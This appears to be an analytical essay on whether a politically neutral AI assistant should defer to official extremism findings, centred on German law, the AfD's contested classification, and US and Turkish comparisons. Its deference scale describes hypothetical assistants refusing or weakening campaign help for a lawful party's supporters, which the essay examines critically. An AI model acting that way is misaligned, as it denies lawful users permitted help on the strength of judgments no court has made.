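# Should a politically neutral AI assistant defer to national judgments about extremism?

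## What would it mean for an AI assistant to defer to a state's judgment about extremism?

Some democracies officially designate parties or movements as threats to their constitutional order. In Germany, the domestic intelligence service can classify a party as extremist and put it under surveillance, and the Federal Constitutional Court can dissolve it. Other countries keep lists of extremist or terrorist organisations. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer political questions for people in most of the world, and their developers generally want them to stay politically neutral. Those developers have to decide how, if at all, an assistant should take account of a state's finding that a party is a danger to democracy.

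Take the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a right-wing party with seats in the federal parliament. The intelligence service classified it as "confirmed right-wing extremist", though in February 2026 a Cologne court ordered the service to stop using the label until judges settle whether it is lawful, as Shelton and Hallam (2026) reported in *German intelligence must pause extremist label for AfD*. Suppose a user makes four requests about the party:

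- Summarise its programme.
- Say whether it is extremist.
- Write a campaign speech for it.
- Advise me whether to vote for it.

Deferring to the official finding means something different in each case. For the summary, the only issue is whether to include the finding in an answer about tax and migration policy. For the question about extremism, the finding nearly answers it, and deferring means giving the agency's conclusion instead of any assessment by the assistant. The speech calls for help more than facts, so deferring would mean refusing to help or helping less well. For the voting advice, deferring would give a state agency's view more weight in a choice that the same state leaves to the voter.

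### Militant democracy

Official findings of this kind rest on the doctrine of militant democracy, under which a constitution lets the state restrict parties or groups before they gain power if they seek to abolish democracy. Acting this early is controversial. Every state punishes armed revolt, but a militant democracy also acts against organisations that may have broken no law and may be winning votes.

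According to Croce's *Democracy constrained or militant* (2024), scholars generally trace the model to two articles that the political scientist Karl Loewenstein published in 1937. In the first, *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937), Loewenstein argued that fascism was a technique for taking power, with very little ideology behind it, and that the technique could succeed only under democratic conditions. In his account, a fascist party registers as a legal party and wins seats. It then uses free speech and parliamentary privileges to discredit the institutions it sits in, while building a uniformed militia. By the time the government reacts, fear of civil war holds it back.

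Loewenstein's cautionary example was the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that ended with Hitler's rise in 1933. Its parliament passed a law to protect the Republic after the murder of the politician Walther Rathenau in 1922, but Bavaria openly defied the law and judges weakened it. A ban on political uniforms came only in the spring of 1932 and lasted less than two months. Hitler then became chancellor by legal appointment. Loewenstein admitted that the collapse had too many causes for a single explanation, but held that the Republic "foundered on its own concepts of constitutional legality".

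The second article, *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (1937), surveys fourteen groups of measures that other European states were taking against extremism, from bans on parties and political uniforms to limits on speech and special political police. Most legislators avoided naming a target. Finland's parliament passed laws in 1930 aimed at the Communists, and when the far-right Lapua movement rebelled soon afterwards, the government used the same laws against it. In 1936, Swiss ministers proposed a bill against the Communist Party by name, but it met so much protest that the upper house rewrote it as a general ban on subversive movements.

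In these countries the government itself usually decided which party was subversive, and only some allowed an appeal to a court. This did not much trouble Loewenstein, who praised Estonia, by then a one-party state, for preserving democracy "by undemocratic methods". Critics, including Croce, think the doctrine can itself harm democracy. The drafters of West Germany's post-war constitution, the Basic Law, kept the doctrine. According to *Procedural Fairness in a Militant Democracy*, they weighed the risk of doing nothing against the risk that somebody would use its measures against democracy itself, so they took the power to use the strongest ones away from politicians and gave it to the Federal Constitutional Court.

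### Four official acts

When people say loosely that a state has "declared a party extremist", they may mean any of four acts, which are carried out by different bodies and have very different effects.

A classification is a finding by an intelligence service that a group is suspected or confirmed to be extremist. In Germany, the Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution and sixteen state offices make these findings. *Prüffall, Verdachtsfall, Vorliegen einer gesichert extremistischen Bestrebung* (2024), by the German parliament's research staff, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, describes three stages. In a "test case", officers mostly read newspapers, speeches and other public material. Once they have concrete indications that support a suspicion, the group becomes a "suspected case", and officers may use informants, observation and recordings. The group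 becomes "confirmed extremist" when the indications amount to certainty. These labels measure how sure the office is, not how dangerous the group is. They are the agencies' own working categories and do not appear in the federal statute. A group can receive one without doing anything illegal, and can challenge it in court.

Classification does not ban a group, but it brings surveillance and, because the office publishes many of its findings, stigma. Hohnerlein (2024), in *Verfassungsfeindlicher Klimaaktivismus?*, pointed to both effects in the case of Ende Gelände, a climate protest group that the office listed as a suspected case of left-wing extremism. Hohnerlein considered the listing unlawful.

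In Germany, a party can lose public funding only through a court ruling. If the federal government or either chamber of parliament applies, the Federal Constitutional Court can cut off a party's state funding for six years if the party works towards abolishing the free democratic basic order, the legally protected core of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. The judges unanimously did this in January 2024 to Die Heimat, a small far-right party formerly called the National Democratic Party of Germany (NPD), according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024). Die Heimat remained a legal party, and the ruling had little financial effect at the time because the party had already lost its entitlement through its poor result in the 2021 election.

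A party ban dissolves the party. The same three bodies may apply for one, and two-thirds of the judges in the responsible senate must agree, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Proceedings Concerning the Prohibition of Political Parties*. The Court has banned two parties, the neo-Nazi Socialist Reich Party in 1952 and the Communist Party of Germany in 1956. Under the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 23 October 1952* (1952), the Socialist Reich Party's deputies lost their seats, its assets went to the state for charitable purposes, and nobody could found a replacement. In 2017 the Court refused to ban the NPD. It found that the party wanted to abolish the free democratic basic order and was working systematically towards that, but that nothing suggested it could succeed. A ban "is not a means for prohibiting views or an ideology", according to the Federal Constitutional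 Court's *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017). The funding rule does not require a party to have any prospect of success, so the NPD could lose its funding without being banned.

Only the Federal Constitutional Court may declare a German party unconstitutional, and until it does, the party keeps its legal rights, a rule lawyers call the party privilege. In the Communist case, the Court explained that it cannot open proceedings itself and that the government's decision to apply is a political one (Federal Constitutional Court, 1956). A party may therefore be legal because the Court refused to ban it or because nobody has applied for a ban, so the absence of a ban does not necessarily mean that the Court has cleared the party.

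Designation means adding an organisation to an official list of terrorist or extremist groups, a decision usually made by the executive. Depending on the country, it can freeze the organisation's assets or make membership a crime. Britain added the Islamist movement Hizb ut-Tahrir to its list in January 2024. A Czechoslovak statute of 1933, which Loewenstein admired, gave the government a similar power. It could dissolve any party that in its own opinion endangered the republic, and a court could review the order afterwards. Shortly before, officials had banned the National Socialist parties of the country's German minority by administrative order. By 1935 a reorganised party had the support of almost seventy per cent of that minority.

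An assistant that deferred to "the state" without separating these acts would give an intelligence officer's suspicion the same standing as a court's verdict.

### What neutrality can mean

A politically neutral assistant doesn't favour any side on contested political questions. This can mean that the assistant has no opinion of its own, and lays out positions without ever stating a preference. It can also mean treating requests even-handedly, so that someone who wants a speech for the AfD gets the same depth, quality and willingness to help as someone who wants one for the Greens. Or it can mean giving each view space in proportion to the evidence for it, or to the number of people who hold it.

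On an ordinary policy dispute, these standards mostly lead to similar answers, but with a classified party they soon lead to different ones. Asked whether the party is extremist, an assistant with no opinions reports what the agency found and what the party replies. If the evidence points heavily one way, proportion to evidence requires saying so, which looks a lot like an opinion. In an overview of all the parties in an election, equal depth would give Die Heimat, which won 0.1% of the vote in 2021, as long an entry as the largest party, while proportion to support would give it a line at most. Evidence and support can also conflict. The AfD had an election success in 2026 in Saxony-Anhalt, where its state branch has carried the "confirmed extremist" label since 2023, as the German newsroom Correctiv notes in *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*. An assistant can also be even-handed about campaign speeches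 by refusing to write them for any party.

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) offers eight techniques for approximating neutrality in a single response, across one system, or across all the systems in use. It compares them on five qualities, including fairness (impartial treatment of all viewpoints) and safety (avoiding harm to the user and others). These two conflict when a state classifies a party as extremist, because officials have concluded that the party's viewpoint itself threatens other people's rights.

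*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead defines a neutral answer as one that wins the greatest equal approval from opposing sides, on the grounds that one information source everybody trusts is better than several that hostile camps trust separately. That goal is attractive, but it depends on first deciding who the sides are. If AfD voters count as a side, an answer that simply adopts the state's classification of the party will probably fail the test. A developer who doesn't count them has already deferred to the state in choosing the sides.

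### Levels of deference

Deference is a matter of degree, so the options can be compared on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 1 depends on attribution, which means reporting which body made a judgment and when, without adopting the judgment.

| Level | Summarise the programme | Say whether it is extremist | Write a campaign speech | Advise on voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: ignore the judgment | Programme only | Discusses aims and conduct, never the finding | Writes it | Compares policies with the user's priorities |
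| 1: report it with attribution when relevant | Programme only, unless the user asks about legal status | Gives the finding, its author and date, and the party's reply | Writes it | Adds the finding as something a voter may weigh |
| 2: raise it unasked whenever the party comes up | Programme plus a note on the finding | As level 1 | Writes it, with a note beside the speech | Always includes the finding |
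| 3: adopt it as the assistant's own description | Presents it as an extremist party's programme | "Yes" | Writes it, but calls the party extremist in its own remarks | Calls the party extremist while comparing |
| 4: help the party's supporters less than others | Thinner summary for an apparent supporter | "Yes", and no help with a rebuttal | Refuses, or writes a weaker speech | Won't set out the case for the party |
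| 5: withhold information | Refuses, or omits parts | Gives the finding, omits the party's reply | Refuses, and supplies no facts for one | Leaves the party out of the options |

Up to level 2, the assistant varies only which facts it mentions. At level 3, it endorses the state's conclusion, which is awkward if a court later suspends or overturns that conclusion. At level 4, it gives worse service to people whose opinions may be lawful. Level 5 affects everyone, including journalists and political opponents who want to know what the party proposes.

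The answer about extremism changes at level 1, but the text of the speech does not change until level 4, so one number for an assistant's whole behaviour would mislead. A developer could choose level 1 for factual questions and level 4 for speeches, or set the level by the type of official act, deferring more to a ban than to a classification. An assistant can also skip levels, for example by refusing to write the speech without ever calling the party extremist.

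### Why neither course is neutral

If the assistant treats a party the state has classified as extremist exactly like any other, its developer overrides a judgment that officials reached under a democratic constitution, subject to review by independent courts, and replaces it with the company's own idea of equality. That idea goes further than German constitutional law does. In the Die Heimat case, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the principle of democracy guarantees parties equal opportunities only to the extent that they respect fundamental democratic principles.

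An assistant that treats the party differently takes a side in that country's politics. Germany's intelligence service answers to the interior minister, who normally belongs to a party that competes with the one being classified. Citizens also disagree about what should follow from the service's findings. In a May 2026 poll cited by Correctiv, 47% of respondents opposed banning the AfD and 38% were in favour. A classified party keeps its legal rights, so an assistant at level 4 would impose a disadvantage on its supporters that no court has ordered.

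Level 1 is the mildest kind of difference, but somebody still has to decide when the finding is relevant. The party's opponents will think that a voter asking for advice obviously ought to hear about it. Its supporters will reply that the assistant doesn't volunteer the other parties' funding scandals or lost court cases, which is a fair objection unless it does.

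## How does Germany judge parties, and how settled is its judgment of the AfD?

In Germany, the domestic intelligence service can warn the public about a party, but only the constitutional court can ban it, and only after someone applies for a ban. By early December 2026, the courts had settled that the service may treat the AfD as a suspected case of extremism, but had not decided whether it may call the party confirmed extremist. Nobody had applied for a ban.

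### Article 21 and the power to ban

Under the first paragraph of Article 21 of the Basic Law, anyone may found a party, and parties help to form the political will of the people. The second paragraph makes a party unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' behaviour show that it seeks to weaken or remove the free democratic basic order, or to put the Federal Republic's survival at risk. The third, which parliament added in 2017, covers the loss of state funding. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can decide, under the fourth, whether a party is unconstitutional or loses its funding.

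The federal government, the Bundestag (the elected chamber) and the Bundesrat (the chamber of the state governments) may apply for a ban. A state government may also apply, but only against a party organised solely in its own territory. The judges first review the application on paper and can reject it at that stage if it is inadmissible or too weakly supported. Otherwise they hold a hearing and take their own evidence. The two-thirds majority means six of the senate's eight judges, so three can block a ban.

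In 2003, three judges blocked the first case against the NPD because the intelligence services had informants on the party's national and state boards. They believed a party could not defend itself freely while people paid by the state helped to lead it. The case ended without a ruling on the party's aims. In 2017, the Court confirmed that the authorities must withdraw informants from a party's leadership by the time they announce an application to ban it.

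### How the Court's test changed

The Socialist Reich Party had former Nazis in its leadership, ran itself from the top down and won 11% of the vote in Lower Saxony in 1951. The Court banned the party in 1952, and its ruling defined the free democratic basic order for the first time. The order excludes rule by violence or arbitrary power, and rests on the self-determination of the people, freedom and equality. The judges derived a list of features from this definition, including human rights, independent courts and the right to form an opposition.

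The Communist case took almost five years. In its 1956 judgment, the Court held that rejecting the constitution's highest principles does not by itself make a party unconstitutional. The party must also take an actively combative, aggressive stance towards the existing order, which means working according to a plan to weaken and eventually remove it. The judges found such a plan in the Communists' commitment to revolution and the dictatorship of the proletariat. The Communists had won only 2.2% in the 1953 election and lost all their seats in the Bundestag, but the Court held that a party could be unconstitutional even with no prospect of success in the foreseeable future.

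The Court abandoned that last point in the NPD judgment of 2017. It also narrowed the protected order to a core of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. It found that the NPD's aims violated human dignity and were incompatible with democracy. The party wanted a "national community" defined by descent, in which people of foreign origin would have fewer rights even if they were German citizens. But the Court now read "seek" in Article 21 as requiring concrete and weighty indications that success is at least possible. The NPD had never established itself lastingly in a state parliament in more than fifty years, so the Court did not ban it. The Communist Party, banned in 1956, might well have escaped a ban under this test too.

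Parliament responded within months by adding the funding rule, which covers parties "oriented towards" abolishing the free democratic basic order, even if they have no chance of success. When the Court applied the rule to Die Heimat in 2024, it relied again on the party's ethnic idea of the nation. Under the Basic Law, anyone who acquires German citizenship belongs to the people, whatever their ancestry. The dispute about the AfD is largely about whether the party accepts this.

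### What the intelligence service has to show

The service applies a lower standard because its job is to detect dangers early. The Cologne Administrative Court (VG Köln) set out the current requirements in *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen* (2026), the order that suspended the AfD's "confirmed extremist" label.

The domestic intelligence service can classify a party as a "test case" based on first indications of extremism that are too weak to justify secret methods. In January 2019 it announced that it was treating the AfD as a test case, and six weeks later the Cologne court barred it from saying so publicly. The statute lets the service inform the public about suspicions that have enough substance, and a test case does not meet that standard.

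To treat a party as a suspected case, the service needs facts, not guesses or hypotheses, but the evidence against the party does not have to outweigh the evidence in its favour. VGH München (2026), Bavaria's highest administrative court, adopted this second point from a 2025 decision of the Federal Administrative Court. The service watches a suspected case to find out whether the suspicion is true, so it would make little sense to require proof first. The indications must still be weighty enough to justify secret methods.

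To classify a party as a confirmed case, the service must be sufficiently certain, based on objective facts, that people in the party are working against the free democratic basic order. Some doubt may remain, since the service is interpreting political statements and predicting conduct. It must also show that this hostility shapes the party as a whole, so extreme remarks by individual members are not enough if the party is otherwise loyal to the constitution. The service has largely the same legal powers as in a suspected case, but a stronger finding can justify more intensive surveillance.

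At both stages the service may use lawful speech as evidence. VG Köln rejected the AfD's argument that statements protected by freedom of opinion must not count against it. A call to abolish a constitutional principle counts as evidence, but mere criticism of the principle does not. Judges can also infer an intention to act more readily from a politician's words than from a private citizen's, because parties exist to bring about change.

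The service does not have to hear the party before classifying it, but the party can sue afterwards. It has good reason to, because a confirmed classification can drive away members and supporters, and can affect individual members who hold gun licences or want to be civil servants or judges.

### Surveillance of the left, and the Ramelow ruling

The same statute applies to the left. The German Communist Party, founded in 1968, contests elections legally while the service's annual reports list it as left-wing extremist. The Left Party (Die Linke) has sat in the Bundestag and in state governments, and for years the service also monitored it because of Marxist currents within the party.

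The people the service watched included Bodo Ramelow, a Left Party politician who sat first in Thuringia's state parliament and then in the Bundestag. The service kept a file on him from public sources. The Federal Administrative Court approved the file in 2010, although nobody suspected Ramelow personally of hostility to the constitution. It reasoned that even a member loyal to the constitution could strengthen a party containing extremist currents.

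The Federal Constitutional Court overturned that judgment in 2013. It held that watching a member of parliament interferes with the free mandate, because voters may hesitate to contact someone under surveillance. Surveillance can be justified if the member abuses the mandate to fight the free democratic basic order, or fights that order actively and aggressively, but the court held that membership of a partly suspect party was not enough. Fourteen months later Ramelow became minister-president of Thuringia.

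The ruling protects individual members of parliament but did not end the surveillance of parties. VG Köln still relied on the 2010 judgment regarding party surveillance, and it used speeches by AfD members of parliament as evidence about the party. It also repeated a 2010 warning that the service must not supply "ammunition" for election campaigns.

The Ramelow case shows that a finding about a party does not automatically apply to every member, so an assistant should treat a question about one AfD councillor differently from a question about the AfD.

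### Party privilege and the neutrality of ministers

Under the party privilege, a party under surveillance can stand for election, sit in parliament and receive state funding, however hostile it is to the constitution. The criminal ban on a party's symbols also applies only if the party itself has been banned.

The privilege covers only parties. The federal interior minister can ban other associations by order, and courts can review the ban. Ministers used this power in 1993 against the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a separatist organisation, and in 2024 against the Islamic Centre Hamburg, a Shia organisation with ties to Iran.

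Courts have enforced the privilege for both election broadcasts and speeches. In 1978 the Constitutional Court held that public broadcasters could refuse small communist parties' election broadcasts that clearly and seriously broke the criminal law, but could not refuse them because they thought the content hostile to the constitution. In February 2026 an administrative court in Bavaria suspended a city's ban on a speech at an AfD event, citing the equal treatment owed to parties that are not banned (VG Augsburg 2026). To stop a speech, a city must show which unlawful statements are highly likely, and why neither the threat of prosecution nor the police would deter the speaker.

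Ministers have a related duty. They may campaign against any party as politicians, but they may not use the authority or resources of their office to do so. The Constitutional Court worked out the line in four cases:

- In 2014 it rejected a complaint by the NPD against the family minister, Manuela Schwesig. She had told a newspaper that the first aim must be to keep the NPD out of Thuringia's parliament. The judges found that she had spoken as a party politician.
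- In 2018 it ruled against the education minister, Johanna Wanka, whose ministry's website had carried a press release calling for a "red card" for the AfD.
- In 2020 it ruled against the interior minister, Horst Seehofer. He was free to attack the AfD in an interview, but not to post the interview on the ministry's website.
- In 2022 it ruled, by five votes to three, against Angela Merkel. As chancellor, on an official visit to South Africa, she had called the election of a state premier with AfD votes unforgivable.

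Official warnings about extremism are still lawful. In 1975 the NPD complained that the interior ministry's reports described it as hostile to the constitution, and the Constitutional Court dismissed the complaint. Such a description has no legal effect on the party's rights, and the government may publish it as long as it is not arbitrary. In a 2005 case about the right-wing newspaper *Junge Freiheit*, the Court added that an official report must clearly separate groups under suspicion from those whose hostility to the constitution is established.

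The boundary between warning and campaigning is still disputed. The city of Nuremberg belongs to an alliance against right-wing extremism, and the local AfD sued to make it leave. A Bavarian court sided with the party, and the Federal Administrative Court scheduled a hearing for 26 March 2026. Verfassungsblog's *Präventiver Verfassungsschutz durch die Kommune* (2026) argued that the city was protecting the constitution and had not broken its duty of neutrality.

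### What "deferring to Germany" would mean

German law thus combines official warnings with a duty to treat legal parties equally, and an assistant that copied only the warnings would leave out that duty.

On the scale of deference set out earlier, German public bodies mostly work at levels 1 and 2. The intelligence service publishes its findings, with reasons, without being asked. Public broadcasters carry the AfD's election advertisements, and cities allow its speakers to appear. Level 4, at which the assistant helps a party's supporters less than others, has no basis in these rules. The closest parallel is the restrictions that specific statutes place on some civil servants and gun owners.

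Level 3 is harder to place. The Federal Administrative Court has held that people may believe and say that a party pursues unconstitutional aims without waiting for the Constitutional Court to rule. A newspaper can call the AfD extremist on its own judgment. An assistant could do the same, but German law does not require it to.

The comparison is limited because these duties bind the state, and AI companies are private. The Third Way, a small far-right party, took Facebook to court in a case that raised the question of whether private platforms have similar duties to parties. The comparison still shows that a developer cannot justify making an assistant less helpful to AfD supporters by saying that Germany treats them that way.

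### The AfD's changing status

The AfD's status has changed several times since 2019:

| Date | Body | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2019 | Federal intelligence service | Announces that the AfD is a test case |
| 26 February 2019 | Cologne Administrative Court | Forbids it to publicise this |
| 22 February 2021 | Federal intelligence service | Completes a report in favour of monitoring the whole party |
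| 8 March 2022 | Cologne Administrative Court | Upholds the suspected-case classification |
| 13 May 2024 | Higher Administrative Court, Münster | Upholds it on appeal |
| 2 May 2025 | Federal intelligence service | Upgrades the party to confirmed right-wing extremist |
| 20 May 2025 | Federal Administrative Court | Refuses a further appeal against the suspected-case classification |
| 26 February 2026 | Cologne Administrative Court | Suspends the upgrade |
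| 16 June 2026 | Bavaria's highest administrative court | Leaves surveillance by the Bavarian service in place |
| 10 March 2027 | Cologne Administrative Court | Due to begin the main hearing on the upgrade |

The upgrade rested on a report of more than a thousand pages. The service concluded that an ethnic idea of the nation dominates the AfD. For example, it said the party does not regard German citizens with roots in Muslim countries as equal members of the German people. It also cited many statements disparaging migrants and Muslims.

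The AfD sued three days later. It argued that its politicians use "ethnic" terms to describe people and do not demand unequal rights. It also argued that the Christian Democrats had said similar things without consequences. It said "remigration", its slogan for sending migrants back, meant only the lawful return of foreigners who have to leave. It also alleged that the interior minister at the time had ordered the upgrade for political reasons.

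### Why the Cologne court suspended the upgrade

The order was a victory for the AfD, but VG Köln did not clear the party. The judges were sufficiently certain that people within the AfD are working against the free democratic basic order, but not that this hostility shapes the party as a whole, as the upgrade required.

The court gave the most weight to the party's 2025 election programme, which called for bans on minarets and the Muslim call to prayer, and for a ban on headscarves in public institutions. It accepted that the state might lawfully restrict the call to prayer under noise rules, but found the general bans on minarets and headscarves unconstitutional because they single out Muslims and so affect their human dignity. The judges dismissed the programme's professed respect for religious freedom as lip service. They also cited statements by leading politicians, including a 2024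 campaign speech in which the party's co-leader, Alice Weidel, said that Germany's streets were seeing a jihad.

Even so, the court treated these as individual unconstitutional demands about religious practice. It was not convinced that an AfD government would go on to take other rights away from Muslim citizens and make them second-class.

The judges held that "remigration" has several meanings and that which one applies depends on context. The service had counted one AfD post as evidence against the party, but the court disagreed. The post said that migrants who support themselves, adapt and respect the law could stay. The court also found that the demand for remigration "by the millions" did not prove a plan to deport whole groups, since the party could have meant people who might be legally required to leave. The judges called one politician's wish to deny schooling to pupils from migrant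 families an isolated lapse that had found no notable support in the party.

The service had relied on public sources alone. It argued that the AfD words its programme cautiously to hide its real aims. The judges found a strong suspicion of this, but replied that secret methods exist to uncover hidden aims. The service had not told them of any hidden plans. It had collected more statements than in its earlier reports, but in the court's view the new ones were not different in kind.

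Informants might give the authorities the missing proof, but informants in the party's leadership could also cause a later ban case to fail, as they did in 2003.

The Federal Administrative Court had reasoned similarly in June 2025, when it lifted the interior minister's ban on the far-right magazine *Compact*. It found that some of the content violated human dignity but did not yet shape the magazine as a whole. VG Köln cited that judgment repeatedly.

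Before issuing the order, the judges examined the evidence more closely than is usual in urgent proceedings, because secret surveillance cannot be undone. They also applied a strict test, under which the AfD's claim had to look clearly likely to succeed. They ordered the service to delete its announcement and threatened a fine of up to €10,000 for each violation. But they wrote of what was proven "so far", and the main judgment will depend on the evidence available when the court decides. According to the news report *Verwaltungsgericht Köln* (2026), the hearing begins on 10 March.

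### Different answers in different states

The Cologne order binds only the federal service. The state services make their own findings under their own laws. VG Köln counted five states that had classified their AfD branches as confirmed extremist or something comparable: Brandenburg, Lower Saxony, Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt and Thuringia. The judges held that five of sixteen branches were not enough to characterise the national party, and left open whether a majority would be.

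In Bavaria, the state service has been monitoring the AfD as a whole since June 2022. The party's Bavarian branch sued and lost in Munich in 2024. The lower court gave four separate reasons, each sufficient in its view:

- plans to exclude German citizens with foreign roots
- the systematic disparagement of migrants and Muslims
- talk of a violent overthrow in a chat group
- agitation against the institutions of the state

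VGH München refused to allow an appeal in June 2026, because the branch had not successfully challenged the first reason.

The Bavarian and Cologne decisions are compatible. The Bavarian decision concerned whether the AfD was a suspected extremist party, the Cologne decision concerned whether it was a confirmed one, and both courts thought the suspicion well founded. In December 2026, a plain "yes" or "no" would be the wrong answer to a user who asks whether Germany considers the AfD extremist. A correct answer would be that the federal service may treat the party as a suspected case, that a court has suspended the stronger label, and that several states apply that label to their own AfD branches.

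### The argument over a ban, and the election in Saxony-Anhalt

The NPD escaped a ban because it had too little chance of achieving its aims. The AfD could hardly escape one for that reason, since it has seats in the Bundestag and in fifteen of the sixteen state parliaments. A ban case would depend on what the AfD's aims are, and the intelligence service has so far failed to convince the Cologne judges on that point. The judges applied the Constitutional Court's definition of the free democratic basic order, so their doubts are a warning to anyone drafting an application. But those doubts don't bind the Constitutional Court, which would collect its own evidence and could weigh the same statements differently.

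Lawyers have called for an attempt to ban the AfD. In November 2024, seventeen constitutional law scholars told the Bundestag in a joint statement that an application for a ban could succeed. The public is more hesitant. In the May 2026 poll mentioned earlier, opponents of a ban outnumbered supporters by nine percentage points.

The question became more pressing on 6 September 2026, when the AfD won 43.8% of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt. It holds 39 of the 83 seats in the state parliament, as many as the Christian Democrats (CDU), Social Democrats, Greens and Left Party together, according to Knauth's *Siegmund oder eine andere?* (2026). The BSW, which Sahra Wagenknecht founded after leaving the Left Party, holds the other five. Kissmann's *So läuft die Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt ab* (2026) reported that the AfD's candidate for minister-president, Ulrich Siegmund, was therefore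 three votes short of a majority.

On 7 December, Sven Schulze of the CDU was still leading the old government as a caretaker. Parliament was due to vote the next day. According to Deutschlandfunk's *So läuft die Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt ab* (2026), it was doubtful that Siegmund would get the absolute majority he needed in the first two rounds. If he won, he would be the first AfD politician to lead a German state.

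After the election, the AfD gained the chair of the committee that oversees the state intelligence service, the agency that classified the party. Members of the state parliament elected its president, the AfD's Tobias Rausch, to the post on 3 December, according to Deutschlandfunk's *AfD-Politiker führt künftig Kontrollgremium für Verfassungsschutz* (2026). His deputy comes from the BSW. Security officials had been preparing for an AfD government since the election. They feared that it would replace staff at the service and that sensitive information could reach Russia, according to n-tv's *Verfassungsschützer wollen sich vor AfD-Regierung schützen* (2026).

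The AfD has its own reason to distrust the arrangement. In Saxony-Anhalt the intelligence service is a department of the interior ministry, and the CDU hoped to nominate the caretaker interior minister, Tamara Zieschang, against Siegmund. The classification may still be right, since the service must give reasons and courts can review them. But if the AfD took over the ministry, its minister could press the same department to withdraw the label. An assistant that repeated the state's current view would then change its answer about the party even if the party had not changed.

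## How do other countries judge extremism, and how can sound judgments be told from abuse?

Democracies disagree about whether a state may ban parties, and those that allow bans disagree about what justifies one. Authoritarian governments use the same kinds of laws, hearings and lists against their opponents. An assistant that deferred to every official finding of extremism would have to accept Russia's judgment of gay rights activists along with Germany's judgment of neo-Nazis. Dismissing all such findings would also be a mistake, because some rest on good public evidence that a party supported people who were committing murder.

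### How often democracies ban parties

The political scientists Angela Bourne and Fernando Casal Bértoa studied 37 European democracies and found that 20 of them had banned more than 50 parties between 1945 and 2015, as Bourne reported on Verfassungsblog. Their analysis covers 52 bans, 16 of them in Turkey, and excludes parties dissolved on technical grounds such as having too few members. Half of the banned parties were tiny, but about a quarter were large enough to influence elections or the formation of governments. When Turkey is included, regional and minority nationalists, such as Basque and Kurdish parties, were the largest group, with 21 bans.

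A history of dictatorship made surprisingly little difference to whether a country had banned a party. Of the 26 countries that had lived through long periods of authoritarian rule, 15 had banned one, compared with 5 of the other 11. Finland, Ireland and Norway had no law at the time that allowed them to dissolve a party for its ideology or for violence.

PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, has acknowledged that member states impose different sanctions on parties in identical situations. It attributed this to the states' different histories and levels of tolerance. The same party could therefore be legal in Ireland, under surveillance in Germany and dissolved in Turkey, even if all three governments interpreted its programme the same way.

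### The United States: free speech and terrorist lists

The United States has no procedure for banning a party because of its ideas. Congress came closest in 1954, when it stripped the Communist Party of its legal rights, but the authorities rarely enforced the law. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of taking revenge on the government. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Under that standard, an American party could campaign openly to abolish elections, and hardly any of the AfD statements that German judges have weighed could be punished.

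Foreign groups have much less protection. The secretary of state can list a foreign organisation as terrorist if it engages in terrorism, or has the capability and intent to do so, and threatens American citizens or national security. No court has to approve the listing first. The evidence may be classified, and the group has 30 days to challenge the listing in a federal appeals court. Once a group is listed, anyone in the country who knowingly gives it "material support or resources" breaks the law, as The Washington Times (2025) explained. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that such support can include teaching a listed group how to settle disputes peacefully. People may still praise the group if they act independently of it.

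In November 2025 the State Department announced that it would add four European left-wing groups to its list of foreign terrorist organizations. One was Antifa Ost, a German network, and the others were based in Italy and Greece (Hallam, 2025, *US to designate Germany's 'Antifa Ost' a terrorist group*). The department had never before listed groups with alleged links to antifa, according to *Precedent-Setting Antifa-Related Foreign Terrorist Designations* (Arnold & Porter, 2025). Later that month, President Trump ordered officials to begin listing certain chapters of the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement.

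In September, Trump had declared antifa a domestic terrorist organisation, although no American statute provides for a list of such groups. Antifa, short for "anti-fascist", is a loose movement with no national leadership. Just Security, an American law and policy site, objected that the administration had not clearly defined the term.

Antifa Ost did commit serious violence. In 2023 a court in Dresden convicted its member Lina E. and three co-defendants over a series of attacks on people they took to be neo-Nazis. Hungary, which blames the group for assaults in Budapest, listed it before the United States did. But the day after the American announcement, a German interior ministry spokesperson said the threat from the group had recently decreased significantly, since its leaders and most violent members were in custody or convicted. Counter Extremism Project's *Europe's Violent Extreme Left*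 (2026) likewise found that the disruption of the network had reduced the danger, but it also cited the German intelligence service's estimate that 11,600 left-wing extremists in the country were oriented towards violence. Just Security went further than the German ministry, and concluded that the public evidence showed low-level violence in Europe and no real threat to Americans.

German courts had tried individuals for specific assaults, while the State Department had made a security assessment of a whole network and did not have to prove it in court. Anyone who thinks an assistant should adopt Germany's view of the AfD because Germany is a democracy has to explain why it shouldn't also adopt the American view of Antifa Ost.

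### Turkey: the Welfare Party

The Welfare Party (Refah), an Islamist party led by Necmettin Erbakan, won about 22% of the vote in Turkey's 1995 election. It became the largest party in parliament and led a coalition government from June 1996. In May 1997 the chief prosecutor asked Turkey's Constitutional Court to dissolve the party as a "centre" of activities against secularism. Erbakan resigned as prime minister the next month under pressure from the army. On 16 January 1998 the court dissolved the party and barred Erbakan and several colleagues from founding or leading another party for five years.

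A week earlier, the same judges had struck down a legal requirement that stood in the way of this ruling. Under the law on parties, they could treat a party as such a centre only if its members had criminal convictions. But parliament had abolished the relevant crime in 1991, so activity against secularism no longer led to convictions.

The case against Refah rested on the words and conduct of seven leading figures. Its official programme contained nothing hostile to democracy. Erbakan had proposed that citizens choose a legal system according to their beliefs, and had asked his members of parliament whether the change they wanted would come peacefully or with bloodshed. Another member promised to fight "to the end" for sharia. The party answered that the prosecutor had quoted speeches out of context and that a choice of legal systems was a form of freedom of contract. It had also expelled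 three of the members concerned, but the judges thought it had done so only to avoid dissolution.

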